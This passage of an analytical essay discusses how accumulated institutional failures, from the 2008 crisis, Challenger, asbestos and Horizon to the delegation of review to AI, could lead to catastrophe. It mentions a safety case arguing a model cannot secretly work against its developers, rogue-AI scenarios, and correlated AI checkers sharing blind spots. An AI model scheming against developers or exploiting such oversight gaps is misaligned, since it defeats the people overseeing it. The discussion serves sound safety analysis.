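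These results depend on the shape of the repair curve, and nobody has shown that real societies follow it. People can also respond to damage by improving their institutions. If that raised the 0.4 to 0.45, repair would peak at 11.25 and damage would settle at about 43 even with *a* at 11. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. The model makes the same assumption once damage passes 50. Whether a real society would collapse depends on whether damage makes people improve their institutions faster than it wears them out.

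### Chaos and the "hot mess"

In the model, institutions fail because they run out of capacity. They could also fail because too many things happen at once, or because their responses cause new problems.

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn writes that he once expected something like Christiano's story but now expects a messier failure, if one happens. In his scenario, AI systems are aligned well enough to be enormously valuable, but nobody knows how to align the far more capable systems that come next. At least one country develops those systems within six months to three years. At least three developers are within six months of one another, and none is willing to stop. War, misuse, a power grab by a company or a country, and rogue AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Eventually one of them happens, though Hobbhahn can't say which and finds that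 unsatisfying.

Detection works well in this scenario, since almost everyone knows that the situation is dangerous. Developers catch many of their systems' mistakes, and their safeguards always seem good enough to justify releasing the next model. Governments do worse, having created AI safety institutes without much money or a strong mandate and made no plan for an emergency. An institute that does its small job well is still a working institution, though a badly designed one. It is hard to say the same of a government that sees the danger coming and doesn't prepare, because it has failed at the third step, making a timely decision.

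One commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn assumes there will be no warning shot, and thought that a single incident in which misaligned AI killed dozens of people would alarm the public. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits of AI by then. The commenter noted that French voters have accepted the risk of nuclear accidents for the sake of the energy, while German and Italian voters have not, an example that could support either view.

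In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) calls a similar outcome a "hot mess". Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well. But if it turns out badly, he guesses that many problems will have combined to cause this, rather than a single incident. He compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

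In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does significant but limited harm. The American government panics and restricts all new models, so only the laboratories and the security services have the best AI. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Each side hears rumours about the other, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

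Governments in this story notice the attack, decide quickly and enforce their decision. The mistake is in the decision itself, because they correctly judge the attack to be a threat but overlook how secrecy will affect relations with China. Unlike Bales's harms, which weaken the response, this one provokes a vigorous response that creates another harm. More capacity wouldn't help much unless someone was also responsible for considering the effects together.

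Barak expects democratic institutions to cope with some of the individual problems. If AI causes widespread economic pain, he thinks voters will force governments to deal with it, as long as the country remains a democracy. He also expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run. He is less confident about the law, which doesn't account for what AI can do, and about legislatures and courts, which have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. He worries that governments may respond to AI sluggishly, as they did to climate change, rather than quickly, as they did to Covid.

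His guess that a hot mess is the most likely bad outcome follows partly from his definition of it as a "catch-all" category. A category that includes every disaster without a single cause can be the most likely even if each scenario in it is improbable. Both his scenario and Hobbhahn's also end with something sudden, such as a first strike, so an accumulative catastrophe can look like a decisive one at the end. Unlike in a decisive catastrophe, however, preventing the strike might only postpone the disaster, because the conditions that made it tempting would still be there.

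### The 2008 financial crisis

Banks and regulators had worked hard to measure risk before 2008. In early 2007, most large banks were within their own risk limits, held highly rated assets and had more capital than the law required. Within two years, governments had to rescue many of them.

The banks used risk models as their own check. A common measure, value at risk, estimates a loss that a bank should exceed on, say, only one day in a hundred. In 2008 the Swiss bank UBS explained to its shareholders how it had underestimated its risk using this measure. UBS held large amounts of top-rated securities backed by American mortgages. Its model estimated their risk from five years of prices for similar assets, which had barely moved, so the securities hardly counted towards the bank's risk limits. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007.

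Credit ratings were supposed to give investors an outside opinion of mortgage securities, and they depended on estimates of how likely borrowers were to default at the same time. Suppose each of two loans has a 10% chance of default, and a security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the two borrowers always default together, for example because house prices fall, it is 10%. A rating agency that wrongly assumed independence could judge each loan perfectly and still underestimate the security's risk tenfold. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

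Capital rules then rewarded banks for relying on the ratings. An American bank needed at least $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from such loans. The lower requirement made some sense, because other investors would take the first losses. But a bank could legally cut its requirement by 60% by selling its loans and buying securities backed by similar ones.

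All three checks looked mainly at one bank at a time. A bank that needs cash can usually sell securities to other banks, but not if those banks hold the same securities and need cash too. Risk limits made this worse. When prices started to swing, measured risk rose, so careful banks sold assets to stay within their limits. Their sales pushed prices down, which raised measured risk at other banks. Jon Danielsson, Charles Goodhart and other economists had warned regulators about this effect in 2001.

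The first losses in the 2008 financial crisis were small compared with what followed. In July 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke cited estimates that bad loans to risky borrowers would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. American shares can lose that much on an ordinary bad day. But nobody knew which banks held the losses, so lenders stopped trusting all of them. In March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns still met its regulator's capital standard even as its cash reserves fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in three days.

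### Compliance and fraud in the crisis

Fraud contributed to the crisis. Some lenders wrote false incomes on loan applications, and the FBI warned in 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. Lehman Brothers used an accounting manoeuvre to remove up to $50 billion from its balance sheet just before it reported its results. The rating agency Standard & Poor's later paid $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had inflated ratings to win business. These cases are poor evidence that working institutions can fail, because people may have broken one of the four steps on purpose.

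Honest lending would have made the crisis smaller, but probably not harmless. UBS's model, the capital rules and the forced sales were all legal, and none of them needed a false document. The four steps give a mixed result for this lawful part of the system:

- **Detection** was patchy. Regulators could see house prices and lending rise, but they couldn't see who had insured whose debts, because Congress had exempted most of those contracts from regulation in 2000.
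- **Judgement** was worse. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that spreading credit risk among many investors had made the financial system more resilient.
- **Decisions** came late. The Federal Reserve had had the power to ban abusive mortgage lending since 1994, but didn't adopt broad rules until July 2008.
- **Enforcement** was weak in places. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission found that its staff had noticed Bear Stearns' concentration in mortgages but hadn't made the bank reduce it.

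The first two were largely failures of purpose, since regulators were set up to oversee single banks and nobody was responsible for the whole system. A group of British economists and officials gave the Queen a similar explanation in 2009 for why so few people had seen the crisis coming. The last two look more like ordinary failures of performance. The Inquiry Commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed widespread failures of regulation and a breakdown in ethics. Three of the dissenting commissioners replied that countries with very different regulators had also had housing bubbles and failing banks, which makes it less likely that a few better officials in Washington would have prevented the crisis.

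The crisis is good evidence that risks which look tolerable individually can combine so that a fairly small loss sets off a very large failure. It is much weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and took six years to return to 5%, but the financial system survived. The institutions that repaired it were largely undamaged. Central banks could still lend when private banks couldn't, because they create money and don't depend on nervous lenders.

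Ireland came closer to a disempowerment spiral. Its government guaranteed the debts of the country's banks in September 2008, and the cost was so great that the government itself needed a rescue two years later. Ireland recovered with loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. If a crisis damaged every country's institutions at once, there might be no lender able to help.

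## How safety standards fall while professionals follow the rules

Some standards start out strict and slip over the years, while the people who apply them believe they are being careful. By contrast, the banks that met every capital rule in 2007 were meeting standards that had been too weak from the start. Barry Turner, Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan each explained how standards slip. Their cases come from coal mining, ferries and spaceflight, but the same thing could happen in organisations that hand more and more of their checking to AI.

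### How small steps lead to an accident

Turner, a British sociologist, read the official reports on more than 80 accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that the trouble had usually started years before the accident. An organisation begins with beliefs about what is dangerous and rules based on those beliefs. Events that don't fit the beliefs then pile up during what Turner called the incubation period, and people overlook them or explain them away. This period ends when something happens that nobody can explain away. The organisation changes its beliefs and rules only after the disaster.

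One of Turner's main cases was the 1966 disaster in the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Other heaps had slid before, and local people had complained about the ones above the village. But the National Coal Board's engineers thought of danger as something underground, and no British law dealt with the stability of waste heaps. The tribunal that investigated blamed "decent men, led astray by foolishness or by ignorance".

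Turner explains why people miss warnings, but not why their practice keeps moving towards danger. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, suggested a reason in 1997. He pictured people at work as moving around inside a space with three edges: bankruptcy, a workload the staff can't cope with, and accidents that hurt people. Managers see the costs every month, so they push work away from bankruptcy, and workers push it away from exhaustion, which they feel every day. Both pushes move work towards the accident edge, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it.

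Backup safeguards make that edge even harder to see. If one team skips a check and another catches the mistake, the first team learns that skipping the check is safe. Rasmussen discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Before sailing, the company's instructions in effect required an officer to make sure the doors were shut and to be on the bridge at about the same time. Officers got used to leaving once they thought a crew member was on his way to close the doors. The captain had no indicator light, so he assumed the doors were shut unless told otherwise, which had worked on many crossings.

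Vaughan, a sociologist, described a third process, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers see something the design didn't predict and recognise that it could be dangerous. They study it, decide the risk is acceptable, and record the decision. They go ahead, and nothing terrible happens. When the problem returns in a slightly worse form, they compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design.

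Suppose engineers will accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have already accepted. After ten increases of 20%, they accept damage about six times as bad as the worst they had accepted at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), though they would have refused to go that far in one step.

### What engineers saw in the shuttle's boosters

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The designers didn't expect hot gas to touch either ring.

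The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which pressure opened the booster joint instead of closing it more tightly, as intended. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, doubted that this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA kept the basic design but used larger O-rings and thicker shims, and the shuttle began to fly in 1981.

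| Date | What engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Kept flying, and left the damage out of the next top-level flight review |
| 1982 | Tests indicated that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted further erosion, because calculations put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
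| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed first rings and heat had reached a second ring | Accepted the risk; Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded the second | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

In 1984, managers accepted a safety margin of 0.005 inches, or about 5%. A year later, a ring lost almost twice the supposed maximum. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, asked why this hadn't made NASA doubt the whole calculation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, answered that the calculation assumed the first ring sealed, and this one hadn't. He blamed a leak test that used too little air pressure, so that putty in the joint could hide a bad ring. NASA had since raised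 the pressure.

But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. According to the Presidential Commission, 12% of flights had ring problems in the nozzle joints at the lowest test pressure, 56% at the next and 88% at the highest. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could cause this damage but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

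### The night before the launch

The launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by conference call that NASA shouldn't launch with the joints below 53°F, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the cold didn't seem to explain the damage. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers paused the call to talk privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They came back and recommended launching, though their engineers still opposed it.

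In Vaughan's account, the people on the call were doing what NASA's culture had taught them to do. In flight reviews, engineers normally had to support their case with numbers, and managers rejected arguments that rested on intuition. This rule had helped keep careless claims out of earlier reviews. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the engineers didn't have enough data that evening to persuade the managers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's description of the whole history as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

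Better data existed, but the engineers and managers on the call compared flights that had ring damage and left out those that had none. The Commission's flight-by-flight record allows a fuller comparison for the type of joint that failed. All four flights with joints below 65°F had signs of heat or damage in those joints, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The joint temperature at *Challenger*'s launch was 31°F.

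### Did anyone break the rules?

Vaughan rejected the simpler story that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. As Psych Safety summarises her book, no rules were broken. The official record supports her on most of the flight decisions, because a formal review approved them and the engineers' reasons are on file. But NASA's procedures required Marshall to report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, and the Presidential Commission found that the top two levels apparently never heard of it. The 1981 erosion also never entered Marshall's problem-tracking system, unlike other faults.

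The Presidential Commission also found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing objections. Vaughan attributed such gaps to "structural secrecy", in which large organisations pass summaries upwards and bad news can disappear from them without anybody hiding it. This explanation is believable when a briefing leaves out technical detail, but less convincing when it leaves out a warning that a rule specifically required managers to pass on.

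Not everyone had come to see the danger as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president in writing that a joint failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture left out power, since some people saw the danger and others had the authority to overrule them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's harsher conclusion that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous.

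The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 makes Vaughan's explanation more persuasive. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years, and NASA had come to treat repairing the damage as routine maintenance. After *Challenger*, the agency had introduced the label "in-family" for familiar problems so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention, but foam strikes were given the label and so got less. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found no record of the kind of growing concern among engineers that had preceded *Challenger*. The Board still held individuals responsible, but concluded that replacing them wouldn't fix NASA.

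Vaughan wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so it isn't an independent test of her theory. But the accidents were 17 years apart, the managers were mostly different people, and NASA had carried out many of the reforms the earlier investigation recommended. On the four-step test, NASA was very good at detecting damage in both cases but misjudged what the damage meant. Before *Challenger*, it also failed to enforce one of its own reporting rules.

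### The Post Office and its computer

People at NASA persuaded themselves to trust a faulty design, but in the British Post Office scandal the law required courts to start by assuming that a computer was reliable. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

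Fujitsu's Horizon software recorded each Post Office branch's sales and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually expected the person in charge to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many who couldn't explain the gap. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it served little purpose. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't.

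The legal presumption that computers work correctly is convenient for simple devices, since otherwise anyone accused of drunk driving could demand proof that the breathalyser worked. But a defendant with a few months of printouts couldn't search Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, for bugs. Fujitsu had the fault records, and the defence had to know roughly what to ask for. So even if the judge followed the law and the jury weighed the evidence honestly, somebody could be convicted because of a software error. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

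The courts' part in this looks like a failure of purpose, because they applied a rule that suited simpler machines. The Post Office's conduct was worse. In 2013 one of its lawyers, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without mentioning bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness but didn't tell the people his evidence had helped to convict. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew.

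This concealment makes Horizon a poor example of working institutions that fail. An honest prosecutor would have handed over the fault records, and many cases would probably have collapsed. The presumption might still have harmed some people before anyone found the bugs, but not for as long.

### How people review a machine's work

Courts have a legal reason to trust computers, but people often defer to them without one, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had an automated aid that alerted them to problems. Students with the aid caught 59% of the problems it missed, while students without it caught 97% of the same problems. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the researchers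 had told them the gauges were always right.

Experts are misled by wrong AI suggestions less often than novices, but still often. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. The study doesn't show how often such errors occur in hospitals, because almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists had no chance to find out and become more suspicious.

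A large Swedish trial suggests that AI can make breast cancer screening safer when people design the whole process carefully. It assigned about 80,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided which images needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The researchers could check whether delegating to AI was working by counting the cancers detected, but a ministry that uses AI to draft economic policy has no comparable count.

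### Delegation at an AI developer

AI developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers, because it wasn't stealthy enough or didn't understand its situation well enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this safety case and reported on their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One of the routes to harm they describe doesn't require the model to be misaligned.

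The decline begins when teams use AI for low-risk work, such as writing tests and documentation. The AI does this well, so they give it more freedom and check its work less. They then let it do work that senior engineers used to do, under supervision at first. Eventually the AI writes most of the new software and perhaps rewrites much of the old. By then the staff no longer understand the software well enough to recognise when something goes wrong, and their safety checks may no longer suit the software. Barrett and colleagues call this a "functional loss of control".

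Rasmussen's pressures apply here, because every step saves money or effort. Vaughan's process does too, since every success becomes a reason to delegate more. A record of good work is real evidence, but it comes from tasks that people still understood well enough to check, so it is weaker evidence about tasks they can no longer check.

The reviewers call this path "highly plausible" unless developers have robust oversight, but this is a prediction. They had little contact with DeepMind and didn't observe how its teams work. People can also safely depend on tools they don't understand. Most programmers couldn't explain how a compiler turns their code into machine instructions, but this seldom matters because compilers have exact specifications and millions of users who notice errors.

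Medicine offers some early evidence that skills can fade. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4% after they had got used to using it with other patients. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

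### Can AI judge safety research?

Delegating safety research to AI too early would be especially risky, because developers use that research to decide how far they can trust AI with everything else. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise a good research proposal. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored clearly higher. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

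Skill at other work didn't seem to help much. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but did little better than guessing on this one. With only 92 pairs, though, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models don't mean much.

The human standard is also less reliable than it appears. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. The 77% figure comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected partly because the researchers felt sure about them. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter thought neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

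Models do much better when their work is scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human attempts to reach the same results, at about a thirtieth of the cost. So a laboratory has good reason to let AI run its experiments and to keep people in charge of choosing which problems matter. But researchers learn to choose problems partly by running experiments, and if AI runs them all, the next generation may have poorer judgement.

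### More decisions than reviewers

Even reviewers who keep their skills may run out of time. Suppose the number of decisions made by an organisation's AI systems doubles every six months, while the number of human reviewers grows by 20% a year. After three years, there are 2^6 = 64 times as many decisions but only 1.2^3 ≈ 1.73 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer still handles the same number of decisions, the share that people review falls to 1.73/64, or about 2.7%, of its starting level.

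Requiring a person to approve every decision wouldn't stop safety standards from falling. Reviewers who spent an hour on each decision at the start could be spending about 97 seconds on each after three years and still comply with the rule, and an auditor would find a signature on every file.

Reviewing a small share of files can be enough if people choose the right ones. Tax authorities audit only a few returns and still deter a good deal of fraud. But with 64 times as many files, another AI system will probably pick out the suspicious ones. The quality of human review would then depend on how well that system chooses.

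Academic publishing is already under this kind of pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it, and the 99-member committee feared that it could no longer discuss submissions properly. It limited each author to five papers, made the papers public and required a video of an author explaining each one. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without such limits. STOC's public list later showed 1,665, or nearly 17 for each committee member. With 800 papers, a committee of that size would have had about 8 each.

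The conference is also an example of professionals reacting sensibly. The committee noticed the problem early, debated it, and changed the rules openly instead of letting members read each paper less carefully. It calls the new rules experiments. It also allows reviewers to use AI, on condition that this will "support, not replace, their judgment". This is reasonable, but nobody can easily check whether a tired reviewer with 17 papers is complying.

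### Several checkers with the same blind spot

If people can't keep up, an obvious remedy is to have several AI systems check each decision. Suppose three systems examine 1,000 programs, each with one dangerous flaw, and each system misses 100 of the flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only about one of the 1,000 flaws (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1).

Now suppose 80 of the 100 flaws each system misses are of a kind none of them can detect, perhaps because they were all trained on similar data. Then at least 80 dangerous programs will pass all three. Each system is as accurate as before, but together they let through at least 80 times as many flaws. Adding a hundred more systems with the same weakness wouldn't catch any of the 80.

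An engineer who sees three approvals may think three independent experts agreed. The systems will sometimes disagree about other flaws, which makes them look more independent than they are. The organisation may not discover the problem from its records either, because they list only the flaws that somebody found, which excludes these 80.

Separately built systems can share the same errors, a problem older than AI. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer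 about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

Checkers that work in different ways help more than extra copies of the same checker. The cod scientists found their mistake partly because research surveys didn't depend on where commercial skippers chose to fish. A software company could likewise combine AI review with mathematical proofs, physical tests or engineers who haven't seen the AI's verdict. It can also plant flaws to see which ones all its checkers miss, but this only tests for kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of.

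## Why warnings and regulation can come too late

A standard that slips inside one organisation may do little harm if somebody outside notices and a government steps in quickly. But governments are seldom quick. A dangerous technology can pass through four delays before people are safe from it:

1. People are using it, but nobody is visibly worse off yet.
2. The harm is visible, but experts disagree about its cause.
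3. Experts agree, but the government hasn't made a rule.
4. The rule exists, but the harm continues.

The first delay depends on the hazard itself. The second depends mostly on how much proof scientists and officials want, and the third depends on politics. The fourth depends on how much of the dangerous thing is already in people's homes, bodies or machines. If each delay lasts ten years, people live with the hazard for forty years, even if no official is unusually slow.

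### Control is easiest when least is known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought control was still possible, and recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply later and keeping alternatives available.

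Political scientists call a danger that builds up in the meantime a "creeping crisis". Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and in different places. Smaller events give warning of it, attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities never deal with it fully. One of their examples is AIDS, which American politicians ignored for years until the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Governments have prepared better for sudden emergencies. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, observe that almost every bureaucracy in Europe now has a crisis room, but these rooms are of little use until somebody declares a crisis.

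Boin and colleagues suggest several reasons why people let such a danger grow even when they can see it. Treating a symptom well can draw attention away from the cause, which is roughly what happens in Christiano's story when regulators fix every fraud they find. A society may also depend on the thing that creates the danger, such as cheap antibiotics, and decide to accept the danger. And a politician who finally admits the problem may be blamed for having neglected it. The concept is broad, covering migration, wildfires and organised crime, and Boin and colleagues mostly offer questions for later research, so it is more useful for describing slow failures than for predicting them.

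### A hundred years of asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. The *Introduction* to *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories, opens with this hundred-year gap. Gee and Greenberg's chapter in that collection, *Asbestos*, describes the intervening century, which divides fairly neatly into thirds.

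From 1898 to 1931, hardly anyone checked whether asbestos was harming the people who worked with it. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The inquiry didn't look into the other nine deaths and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Factory officials considered the matter again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act. North American insurers needed less proof, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers. When Britain surveyed its asbestos workers, it found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had done the job for 20 years or more. The survey was published in 1930, and the first rules on asbestos followed within a year.

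From 1931 to 1964, the asbestos rules did little. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, not the insulation workers and other users who often breathed more dust, and inspectors brought two prosecutions in 37 years. Meanwhile, people were developing cancers that nobody had known about in 1931. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40. Factories usually became less dusty over that time, so whenever the deaths came to light, a company could blame past conditions, and nobody could prove it wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

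By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain took another 34 years to ban it completely. European imports didn't peak until the mid-1970s. Asbestos was cheap, it provided jobs, and many people believed workers could use it safely with enough care.

Asbestos companies hid evidence. In the 1950s, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the normal risk of lung cancer among long-serving workers at the manufacturer Turner Brothers. Its directors tried to suppress the study, but Doll published it in 1955. Another researcher had to use trade union records because a company wouldn't open its own. Concealment explains some of the delay in the middle third of this period, but little in the first third, when the government's own annual reports contained the warnings, or in the last, when newspapers and television covered the danger. Asbestos companies also formed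 cartels that held back substitutes, which slowed the final ban.

The third delay did great harm. A study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands could have prevented about 34,000 of 52,600 expected cases of disease by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Across the European Union, forecasts from around 2000 put eventual asbestos deaths at 250,000 to 400,000. The fourth delay isn't over, because people who inhaled the dust decades ago are still falling ill. British deaths from mesothelioma levelled off only in the 2010s, at about 2,500 a year.

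### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

General Motors wanted to add a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In 1922, before most drivers had heard of leaded petrol, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead from exhausts would settle as dust in busy streets. Within a few years, about a dozen workers who made the compound had died. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that the Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

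Henderson's prediction does not fit Collingridge's dilemma well, because in 1925 several experts already understood the danger while the technology was still easy to change. Alcohol could also prevent knocking. But the experts lacked proof, and the conference left it to them to find it. Nobody had studied the effects on the public, so the industry could truthfully argue that no harm to the public had been shown.

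A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 people, mostly drivers and workers in garages and factories. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm. It also asked for further publicly funded research, which the Public Health Service never carried out.

Even a careful study of 200 people can easily miss a serious danger. Suppose they all breathe something that doubles their risk of a disease, from 1% to 2%. Researchers would expect two cases without the hazard and four with it. By the usual standard, they can call the effect significant only if they find at least six cases, because six is the lowest number that chance alone would reach less than 5% of the time. With a doubled risk, they would find six or more only about one time in five, and the other four times they could honestly report no significant effect. A looser standard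 would condemn many harmless products, but a government that treats "no significant effect" as "safe" would usually miss this hazard.

For the next 40 years, the companies that sold leaded petrol paid for all the research on the additive. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in people who didn't work with it, including farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these levels were common but far from natural. He and his colleagues showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

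The American government limited lead in petrol in 1973. The industry sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that the Clean Air Act let regulators act before anybody had proved the harm. Regulators were also lucky that carmakers had begun to fit catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits. Lead ruins the converters, so General Motors now wanted it gone too. Once the rules took hold, the average American child's blood lead fell quickly, from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. The last leaded petrol left American pumps in 1995, but 117 other countries still used it in 2002. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the end of its use worldwide to July 2021, and cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

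Industry control of the research accounts for up to 40 of the 70 years between the conference and the end of American sales, a far larger share of the delay than concealment caused in the asbestos case. Some of this control was secret; few people knew, for example, that one public health official who vouched for the petrol in print was also a paid consultant to its maker. But the committee had publicly asked for independent studies, and any Congress in those 40 years could have paid for them. Independent scientists don't automatically study new hazards either. Grandjean finds in *Science for precautionary decision-making* that much academic research on environmental hazards concentrates on a few that are already well studied.

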